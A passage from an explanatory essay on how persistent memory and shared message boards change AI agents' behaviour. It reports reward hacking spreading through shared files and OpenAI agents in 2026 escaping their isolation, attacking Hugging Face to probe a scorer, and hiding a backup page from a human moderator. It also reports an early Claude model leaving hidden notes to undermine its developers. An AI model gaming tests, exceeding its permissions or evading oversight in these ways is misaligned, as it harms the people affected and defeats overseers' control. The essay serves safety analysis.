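*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that rewriting stored lessons can do harm, contrary to the assumption behind many systems that update them after every interaction. It recommends keeping the record of events separate from the lessons drawn from it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a mistake can sustain itself when a faulty rule influences what the agent does next and the agent derives the same rule again from the resulting experience. This resembles the drift of the rewritten note in the ten-session example, except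 that the agent also collects what looks like fresh evidence for its mistake.

### Memory that changes what an agent is willing to do

The sharpest changes involve safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and store the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write malicious code with and without those strategies in its context, using the same model weights both times.

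| What the agent had in its context | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Its stored strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| The same strategies, marked as "for reference only" | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The strategies came from fixing bugs, so probably none of them recommended helping attackers. More plausibly, the advice on completing programming tasks strengthened the model's existing tendency to complete tasks and weakened its tendency to refuse. In that case, the memory changed which existing tendency determined the model's behavior rather than giving it a new goal.

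It's unclear how much of this depended on the content of the strategies. Zhao and colleagues found that lessons could help even with their words replaced by symbols. A similar control, with meaningless strategies of the same length, would show whether the agent became less cautious because of what it had learned or because its context looked like a programming job.

In a further test, Shao and colleagues wrote past experiences for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including feedback on earlier actions. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot, because these had worked before. Across 40 such cases and seven models, agents chose actions that had worked before but now harmed the user or the business 71.8% of the time on average, compared with 0% without memory. Telling the agents to treat the memories as references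 lowered the figure to 51.4%.

Because the researchers wrote these histories to be misleading, the percentages don't measure how often an agent would mislead itself. A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service comes closer, because the agent built up its own memory. Its safety held steady until around round 60, then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds lead to good ratings. The record of what had earned high ratings led the agent to behave as though it had been told to maximise them, although no one had written that instruction in its memory.

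A model may also deliberately try to influence later sessions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) reports that, in tests by Apollo Research, an early version of the model left hidden notes for future instances of itself in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions.

### Changing only the shared file

It is hard to find experiments that change only the record and then check which goal the agent pursues in later sessions. Most of the studies above measured skill, task success or refusals, and several changed the conversation history instead of notes that outlast a session.

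*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes close in some of its 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade tricks such as recognising the test's input and returning the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem. Agents in teams also shared a file showing the code their teammates had submitted, usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

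Among agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of those working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file. Seeing the cheat doesn't account for the whole difference, because the team instructions also included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence and an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents given an empty record without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

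An experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the file allows a fairer comparison. The last two columns below give the chance that two agents would make the same choice, to cheat or not, if each chose independently at the average rate.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the file | Cheated with one | Two agents agree, none in the file | Two agents agree, one in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
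| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 51% | 92% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 84% | 76% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 72% | 51% |

The same kind of change to the record affected each model's consistency differently. It made gpt-5.6-luna go from cheating about half the time to cheating reliably, much as a note makes the policy that picks A or B consistent. It reversed gpt-4.1's usual behavior and made that model only slightly less consistent. It made gpt-5.6-terra close to unpredictable. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same kind of record, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The effect of a record can't be predicted from the record alone, and a test result for one model may not apply to another.

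Vaid suggests that agents may copy a cheat because they treat the file as permission, since it shows that the system accepted the cheat, or because the file contains code that works. Both seem to matter. When a line in the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Agents copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the file presented it as their own earlier attempt, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. A single agent's memory of its own cheating could therefore have much the same effect as a teammate's cheat.

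Warnings helped most before the cheat was labelled as accepted. After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the file showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents without labels, cheating spread to 30% of agents within three rounds when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents.

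These results show that a record can change an agent's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. They are weaker evidence that the record created a new goal. The agents already had a reason to pass the tests and a rule against cheating, and the record affected which one they acted on. If it had given them a lasting aim to cheat, we would expect them to keep cheating on other problems.

Within a single conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly vanished. In that case 39% cheated, against 32%, a gap that could easily be chance with 168 agents in each group. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

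The handover is the part of the study most like an agent with lasting memory, because the conversation ended and only the notes survived. Something in the conversation made cheating persist, and the first agents' notes mostly did not pass it on. A note saying outright that cheating was acceptable might have. The test covered only one handover. A chain of ten agents, each reading and rewriting the notes, would show whether the small remaining difference fades or builds up. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory would produce lasting misalignment.

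## What did the AI agents that shared a message board in 2026 show?

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI built up a shared record that nobody had meant them to have. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how they used it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave the three researchers the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

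The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But they all got their software packages from the same server, and some found that they could leave messages there in the names of folders they created. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mostly hoping to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

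### A memory that outlasted its writers

The computers the agents ran on sometimes reset, which returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Some agents apparently began saving copies of their notes on the board to keep them after a reset.

One agent also used the board to take over another's work. The board's founder, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for the founder's notes. The founder posted a dossier of its findings and current projects. In its reasoning, the newcomer called the founder its predecessor, and it skipped an inspection because the dossier showed that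 the founder had already done it.

This handover worked better than the one in Vaid's experiment, where the first agents' notes mostly failed to pass on their cheating. But the newcomer had the same task as the founder and asked for the notes. The newcomer probably had the aim already, and the dossier gave it knowledge and plans.

Some practices spread through the board too. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys so that readers could check who wrote them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and took up the practice.

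But some similarities between the agents didn't come from reading the board. One agent set up a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time other agents adopted it.

The record was even useful to a different model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on July 19 agents running on another internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the server. The second model had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

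### Who gave the orders

The founder's successor became the board's main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

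Agents used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, and treated some shared resources as having an "owner". One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents on the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file with a copy. When the first agent returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over.

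The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause, and concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. They didn't test this, and they admit it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

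One kind of experiment did require more than one agent. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't observe the scorer running. Some agents therefore arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted, when only other agents could use it. Together, the agents and the board could learn something that no single agent could, whatever goal they used it for.

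### Did agents give up their own tasks for the group?

These experiments could cause the agent running them to fail its own task. In other experiments with the same risk, an agent tried to take down the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version. Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left, and sometimes pressured them. When one agent promised to take part and then asked for a delay, another urged it to keep its word because the result "saves hundreds".

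Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, because they had seen a reverse-engineered copy of their answer and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. They called this being "poisoned". In the interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks whether such agents were really making a sacrifice.

An agent might volunteer for an experiment that would eliminate its own chance of passing but raise the chance of each of 700 others by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the others would gain 0.7 passes. If one agent controlled the whole group and wanted as many passes as possible, it would run the experiment whenever the volunteer's chance was below 70%. An agent that cared only about its own task would refuse if it had any chance of passing. A volunteer that thinks its chance is zero has no selfish reason to refuse, so its agreement is weak evidence that the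 group was acting as a single agent.

The agent that first proposed the scorer experiments had more to lose. It was preparing an ambitious version for its own submission but abandoned it minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high and the likely benefit small. We would expect a separate agent to do this, although an agent that cared about the whole group might have done the same if it expected to learn so little.

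Everyday cooperation is better evidence of concern for the group. Agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. But OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the agents to collaborate, so each agent may already have had the habit of helping before it joined the message board.

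### Did the board supply the goal?

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
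| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost all of the agents sought something that could help with their own test, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment. They had similar problems because most agents on the board had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. About 95% of the agents also ran on the same research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

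This makes the group look more like Isbell's organisation, whose members want the same thing but can't communicate properly, than like the policy that picks goal A or B at random. The board gave agents with a common aim a way to share facts and divide the work. The agents may not have had many conflicting aims to reconcile.

Agents joined the attack quickly, but that doesn't change this conclusion. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have done so only briefly. Participation had been about 20% until one agent confirmed a way of reading files on Hugging Face's servers. So a new discovery on the board could redirect hundreds of agents within hours. It changed their method, but most of them still wanted to get past the scorer.

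These agents were also a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most had found the board while looking for ways to cheat, and all 533 had stayed, so we can't infer from the 90% figure how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages. OpenAI quotes some agents that read about the attack and declined to take part, one because it was "clearly unethical".

OpenAI also erased a board, though not as an experiment. Agents had been leaving one another messages on the server since May. On July 6, while dealing with a security problem, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which wiped the messages. Tests resumed the next day, and by the end of July 8 agents had started two new boards. The founder of the second, which became the main one, did not know about the first. Under the intervention test described earlier, if a goal returns after someone erases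 the whole record, it must have a source other than the record. Here the likely sources are the impossible tasks and the model's training.

But the earlier boards may have helped shape the main model's weights, and wiping the server would not have undone that. OpenAI trained the model while agents were using those boards, and found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

Some evidence suggests that the board changed what agents were trying to do. Cotra mentions in Patel's interview that a number of agents on the board had tasks that were possible. One agent observed in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary" from the original task. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after a different agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of the four patterns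 that contributed to the incident. However, these examples don't show how common such changes were. The agent that hesitated had already been considering the attack, so the message may have determined which of two tendencies prevailed without giving the agent a new aim.

### What happened when the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. All eleven agents that their analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. Activity fell sharply, although the board and its plans remained.

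The drop in activity doesn't tell us how much the group depended on its coordinators. If the group were like Flint's building site, where workers replace the walls that someone removes at night, we might expect the remaining agents to pick up the plans and carry on. But many ordinary agents had stopped too, which left fewer to do the work. The attack had also revealed little about the scorer, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Some of them returned to working on OpenAI's own server that day, with a new agent in a leading role.

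By then the group had not achieved its main aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they had read in the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so their answers would have passed without any way to fool the scorer. According to OpenAI, none of the later effort raised their scores.

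The board helped spread this mistake. The founder's message to its successor described the scorer as strict, and the successor organised much of its work around getting past the supposed check. Because the agents' belief came from a shared source, their agreement was not independent evidence that it was true. They tried to find out how the scorer worked, but their most successful early experiment revealed only the beginning of the command that ran it.

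The agents' failure to reach a goal isn't evidence that they lacked one. Their behaviour makes sense if we assume that they wanted a passing score and believed in the check. If they had wanted a passing score without holding that false belief, we would have expected them to submit their answers on the first night. An observer therefore had to know both what the agents wanted and what was on the board to predict what the group would do. But the prediction works equally well whether we think of the group as hundreds of agents with similar goals and the same false belief or as a single larger agent.

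Later agents may have come closer to the group's aim. Cotra reads OpenAI's timeline as showing that the agents of July 19 built on the earlier work and completed a step the first group had never managed towards replacing the test programs. If so, the project continued through the record even though the original coordinators had stopped and the new agents ran on a different model. Those agents were also taking a cybersecurity test and had their own reasons to pursue the result.

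### A second board, on a public wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) describes a similar case, in which AI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki that had received only 20 edits in the past decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the episode. Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were probably a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

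The agents' tasks usually consisted of five questions to look up on the web. An agent might have over fifteen minutes for the first question, then a long break, then only about a minute for each of the others, so an answer that another agent had already posted would be very useful. The agents saved answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions, although OpenAI had meant them to read the internet without writing to it.

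The agents' first successful posts, on May 24, were lists of useful links. They began to address one another openly on June 16, and Willison's timeline shows about 13,000 edits over the following week. On June 19 an agent noticed that a human moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so the moderator would reach it last.

The posts stopped abruptly on June 22, probably because OpenAI intervened. The wiki was still there, but no agents wrote on it after that, apart from a brief burst of edits in early July.

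The wiki agents seem to have worked together less closely than the agents on the Hugging Face board. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 different names among the posters, or about five posts per name, compared with nearly 60 messages and files per agent on the Hugging Face board. The comparison is rough because one agent could have used several names. Separate agents exchanging answers to the same kind of test can explain most of what we know about the wiki agents' cooperation. Von Arx and colleagues had only the text on the wiki, not the agents' private reasoning, so they couldn't see why an agent posted something or whether it cared about the others.

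Such boards may not be rare. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered.

### A group agent or a systems failure?

Some critics object to describing the agents as a group with its own aims. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. She argues that it suits the company to suggest that its models have autonomy or intent that they don't have. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB, a university in Brussels, blames inadequate scoring and detection, not malicious intentions, and thinks that describing AI in human terms shields technical blunders from scrutiny.

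Much of the criticism concerns Patel's writing about the incident. *Models Don't Go Rogue* objects to his talk of "secret AI civilizations", and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* objects to phrases such as "sacrificed themselves". The second essay favors the dry style of an accident report and treats the incident as more a systems problem than an alignment problem.

OpenAI's own tests partly support the critics. The company had run the agents without the standing instructions and safeguards it uses in its products. When it later added the instructions and software from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. The attack therefore wasn't simply the result of an aim in the model's weights that it would pursue in any setting.

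Weak security explains how the agents could reach one another and the internet, but not why hundreds of them worked on the same projects. A goal helps explain that, and we can attribute one without assuming malice or feelings. For example, we can say that an agent "ran an experiment that it expected to end its chance of passing" instead of "sacrificed itself" without changing any prediction. OpenAI calls the agents an "automated agent collective" and also accepts that its safeguards failed.

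Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They warn that this may have led them to exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the group of agents was. They could not run the main model themselves, so they could not test how the same agents would have behaved with an empty board or different messages. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

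Cal Newport, a sceptic, partly changed his account after reading their findings. His *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026) originally described agent swarms as a way of managing prompts, in which one program splits a job into parts and sends each to a model. In an update on September 1, he acknowledged that OpenAI seemed to have run many hundreds of independent agents. A central program would have been enough to explain the agents' coordination, but without one the explanation has to lie in their shared training, the similar tasks OpenAI gave them and what they read on the board.

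## Should risk analysis take the combined system as its unit?

The *unit* of a risk analysis is what assessors test and judge to be safe or unsafe. For an AI agent with lasting memory, the unit could be the model alone, or the model plus everything earlier sessions left for it to read. The choice would have mattered for OpenAI's agents, because testing one agent in isolation would have left out the message board.

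### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that we can't establish safety by examining parts separately. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she gives the example of a valve. Tests can show that a valve is reliable, meaning that it does what its specification requires, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it.

Leveson also describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England in which no part failed. If anything went wrong, the computer that ran the reactor was supposed to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate, as specified. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents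 into the air.

An agent's memory can go wrong in a similar way. In the ten-session example, a session that rewrites the note is keeping an accurate log, and the next session follows the note as written, but together they turn a lapse into a new goal.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, made the related argument that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether an AI model is safe without specifying where people will use it. For example, a phishing email may look just like an ordinary work email with a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write any phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too. They were writing mainly about deliberate misuse and thought the argument was weaker for other kinds of failure. Memory complicates the argument because a store gives the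 model some of the missing context, which can help or do harm.

Some of the limits that make an AI model safer may disappear when the model becomes part of a larger system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes the lack of long-term memory among these limits. It also describes an experiment in which researchers tried to get models to write code with security holes. The success rate was less than 3% for single models and 43% when Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but cautious, was paired with a weaker model whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed.

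Splitting up a task can defeat safeguards even if every part goes to the same model. Will Anderson's essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) describes how a hacking group had Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and then gave them to other Claude agents. A harmful project could be divided between sessions in much the same way through a notes file. But groups aren't always more capable than their members. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which a coordinated group found about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text.

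Anderson is more worried about many agents failing at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance of misbehaving. If they fail independently, about 10 will misbehave, and there is almost no chance that more than 50 will. Now suppose they all read the same store, and there is a 1% chance that something in it makes all 1,000 misbehave. Otherwise none do. The average is 10 in both cases, so we can't tell from the failure rate of single agents which situation we are in.

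### What a full memory changes

An agent can become less safe as its memory fills, even if nobody attacks it. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, began with an email assistant working through the old mailbox of an employee at the American energy company Enron. Unsafe replies accumulated as the months passed, but this also happened with an assistant that had no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Anyone who only counted failures over time would therefore have wrongly attributed the effect of the changing emails to memory.

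To separate the two, the researchers froze copies of an agent's memory at intervals and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it save anything new. They also gave the requests to the same model with no memory. They attributed a failure to memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe part to something stored. In one case, a memory system had merged two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

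In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, failures due to memory became more common as the memory store grew. These failures affected about 30–50% of requests at their peak with memory designs that searched widely through old material, but mostly 10–20% with a design that favoured recent material. The stress test used requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so these percentages don't measure how often such failures happen in everyday use. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

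A second experiment used agents that work on a developer's computer and keep their notes in plain files. Each agent had a note among its own that, if followed carelessly, would lead it to expose passwords or similar secrets. The researchers varied only the amount of routine, unrelated material around the note, up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments). With more of this material, agents exposed secrets more often in all seven combinations of model and software tested, and no agent pointed out the problem. The researchers suggest that safety instructions have less effect in a longer text, and that routine talk about configuration makes secrets seem ordinary. Repeating the experiment with meaningless filler, like the text Arike and colleagues used in their study of goal drift, would help to separate these explanations.

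This is the best evidence for testing the model and its memory store together. It is also evidence against deciding what to test by asking whether something is an agent, because no goal in the model or the notes explains the severance promise. The same was true of the false account number, but an attacker had put that number in a memory store, and no attacker was involved here.

### Why the model still matters

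A fault in a model carries over into every system that uses the model. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules favouring either are unhelpful.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that features that stay the same wherever an agent works, such as its training, can cause whole classes of incidents. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. An investigator who examined one user's conversations at a time would have kept finding the same fault but not its source. But the case also partly supports Leveson, because OpenAI suspected that several changes, including some meant to make better use of memory, had each looked beneficial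 alone but caused the flattery in combination.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR asked for investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wanted outside researchers to be able to rerun the models in similar situations. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at four large companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An explanation that depended on one message board could not cover all of them. But METR also wanted to know how the agents' working conditions had contributed, so it was not proposing to study the models alone.

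Models can react very differently to the same kind of stored instruction. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes tests in which an attacker planted a rule telling the agent to send out private data. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and o3 followed the rule in nine or ten runs out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5 refused, and some other Claude models saved warnings instead of the rule. Choosing a different model might therefore protect a company more than cleaning its data stores would.

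But a model's good result may not carry over to a new setting. Some models in those tests sent nothing when asked to draft a message, but leaked the data when asked to send one. Newer OpenAI models were not consistently safer than older ones. In a store that several models share, one model could save a rule that it never acts on, and another could obey it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 with a full memory exposed secrets in 10% of tasks with one agent program and 30% with another, so we can't say how safe it is in that condition without specifying which program runs it.

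Some advocates of a system-wide approach agree that it can't replace work on individual models. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, warn that groups of agents may behave in harmful ways that their members' properties don't predict. They propose rules for whole markets of AI agents, but would also require every agent to be safe enough on its own before taking part.

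### Edges and owners

A model has a fixed set of weights and usually one developer, while a memory store changes daily and may contain text from an engineer, a customer, an attacker and several models. If assessors include the store, they may also have to consider the website a note came from, the search program that retrieved it and the manager who decided not to review it.

Leveson shows that accident investigations outside AI face the same difficulty. In 1995, an airliner crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot selected the wrong navigation beacon by typing "R" instead of "ROZO". One could blame the pilots for not checking, the flight computer for giving no warning, or the chart for labelling the beacon "R". One could also blame the airline's training, the manufacturers, or the lack of an international standard. Each explanation fits the facts, and Leveson thinks investigators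 choose where to stop for practical reasons. They can stop early if they only want someone to blame, but they need all the explanations to prevent another crash.

But companies also need to know who is responsible. It is hard to hold anyone to account for what a large group of agents does, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "problem of many hands". They propose giving each agent an identity that it can't forge, tied to a legal owner. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people think of safety as a property of models partly because that would make liability simple. If a model failed to meet its guarantees, the company that made it would pay.

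For an agent with notes, a sensible boundary would include everything that someone could change to prevent the harm in question. That covers the notes, the search program and the permissions, each of which an identifiable person or company controls. Similarly, when a cause could belong either to an agent or to its surroundings, Ezell and colleagues recommend using whichever category makes it easier to find a remedy.

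Including the store also gives assessors something they can read. Tomašev and colleagues think it may be easier to govern visible exchanges between agents than to align the hidden workings of a single mind. For example, they suggest charging agents a fee for filling a shared memory with redundant text, because that text makes searches worse for everyone else. In the office simulations, Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that read what an agent had retrieved and predicted whether its reply would be unsafe. The monitor caught 97–98% of the failures due to memory before the agent wrote anything. But judging from its scores, about half of its warnings were false alarms, so a company that blocked every flagged reply would also block a lot of useful work.

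Engineers who use Leveson's method map who or what controls each part of a system and look for ways that control could fail. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns that the more detailed such an analysis is, the more easily people may assume a system is safe because it passed. The paper also leaves open how useful the method is for AI.

### When a goal makes a difference

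If harm can build up without a goal, assessors might decide to ignore goals altogether. Talk of a system's goals may also mislead people about where the fault lies, which was Khlaaf's objection to descriptions of OpenAI's agents. But Khlaaf isn't opposed to studying whole systems. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Khlaaf had proposed using a method based on Leveson's work to analyse behaviour that emerges when parts of an AI system interact. That method doesn't require attributing a goal to the system.

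Hammond and colleagues recommend attributing a goal to a group only when doing so helps predict what the group will do. They imagine moderation bots on a social network that together gradually shift users' political views, although each bot only filters content or tries to keep people engaged. In early 2025, they called such ideas quite speculative and knew of no group of advanced AI agents that had formed a collective agent or posed an obvious risk in this way.

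Whether a system has a goal matters most when someone tries to fix the problem. The agent that promised £20,000 was not trying to make a promise, so it probably would not have made one if its search hadn't returned the merged figure. A system pursuing a goal may find another route when someone blocks the first, or recover the goal from other records when someone deletes one note. Assessors should therefore include the store whether or not they think it supplies a goal, and then ask about goals to predict whether a fix will last.

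The question also affects arguments that current AI is safe. On Carlsmith's account, scheming requires a goal that lasts across contexts. Will Anderson argues that a safety case built on evidence that a model has no such goal would fail, because something in a shared code repository could make many agents misbehave together even if none of them had a lasting goal. Anderson considers this less dangerous than a group of coordinating schemers, but thinks that AI companies underestimate it.

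### One coding agent, assessed four ways

Suppose a coding agent has worked on a company's payment software for six months. Assessors want to know how often it exposes a password when someone asks it to check that the software is running properly. They could run the same model on the same request in four versions of its environment, with a fresh copy for each run. The results in this table are invented.

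| Version | What the agent can read | Runs that expose a password, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | The request and the code | 2 |
| Empty store | The same, plus instructions for using its memory | 4 |
| Inherited store | The same, plus six months of notes | 30 |
| Edited store | The same, but without a note on how to run the check | 6 |

Comparing the agent alone with the agent given an empty store shows whether the memory software changes its behaviour before there is anything to remember. The difference between 2 and 4 could easily be due to chance, but the effect can be larger. In Vaid's experiments, one extra sentence in the instructions seemed to make agents cheat far more often even when their shared file was empty. Assessors can also let the agent with the empty store work for several sessions and then read what it has written. A test of the model alone could never reveal that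 an agent leaves hidden notes for its successors, as an early version of Claude Opus 4 did.

The increase from 4 with an empty store to 30 with an inherited one is far too large to be chance, so something in the six months of notes matters. An attacker could be the source. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent can save an instruction from a web page as a rule and apply it in a later session, when the page is gone. The agent could also have caused the problem itself. Some tests supply a ready-made memory, but *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) has the model write the store that it later reads. A ready-made store can't show which mistakes a particular model tends to save, so assessors would learn more from notes that the agent wrote during realistic work.

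The company should repeat this comparison when it replaces the model. The new model inherits notes that it didn't write, and the old model's results may not apply to it.

Assessors can test the agent with its inherited store and again with an edited one. Removing the note eliminates 24 of the 26 extra exposures, so the note is a large part of the problem. Smaller edits can locate a cause more precisely. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), for example, changes only whether a stored record lists a past task as a success or a failure. Assessors could also keep the note and delete everything around it. If exposures fell then too, the danger would lie in the combination, and someone who reviewed the notes one at a time might underestimate it.

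After removing the note, assessors should let the agent keep working for a while, because it may write the same note again and undo the repair. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests whether agents with poisoned memories recover, and whether the bad memory leads to harm outside the agent.

The code is also part of the agent's record. If all four versions contain six months of the agent's code, the comparisons measure only the effect of its notes. To measure the effect of the whole record, assessors would have to restore the original code in the first two versions.

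A test can also give a reassuring result for the wrong reason. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* reports that one model stopped before sending out private data because a tool had returned "Task complete". Without checking, the testers would have recorded this as safe behaviour.

The best practical argument for continuing to test models alone is the expense of testing them with every customer's store. A developer with five models and 1,000 customers would have 5,000 combinations to test, and each customer's store would have changed by the following week. It makes sense to test every model alone and with an empty store, then with a sample of inherited stores. The customer can see its own store, so it is better placed than the developer to edit it.

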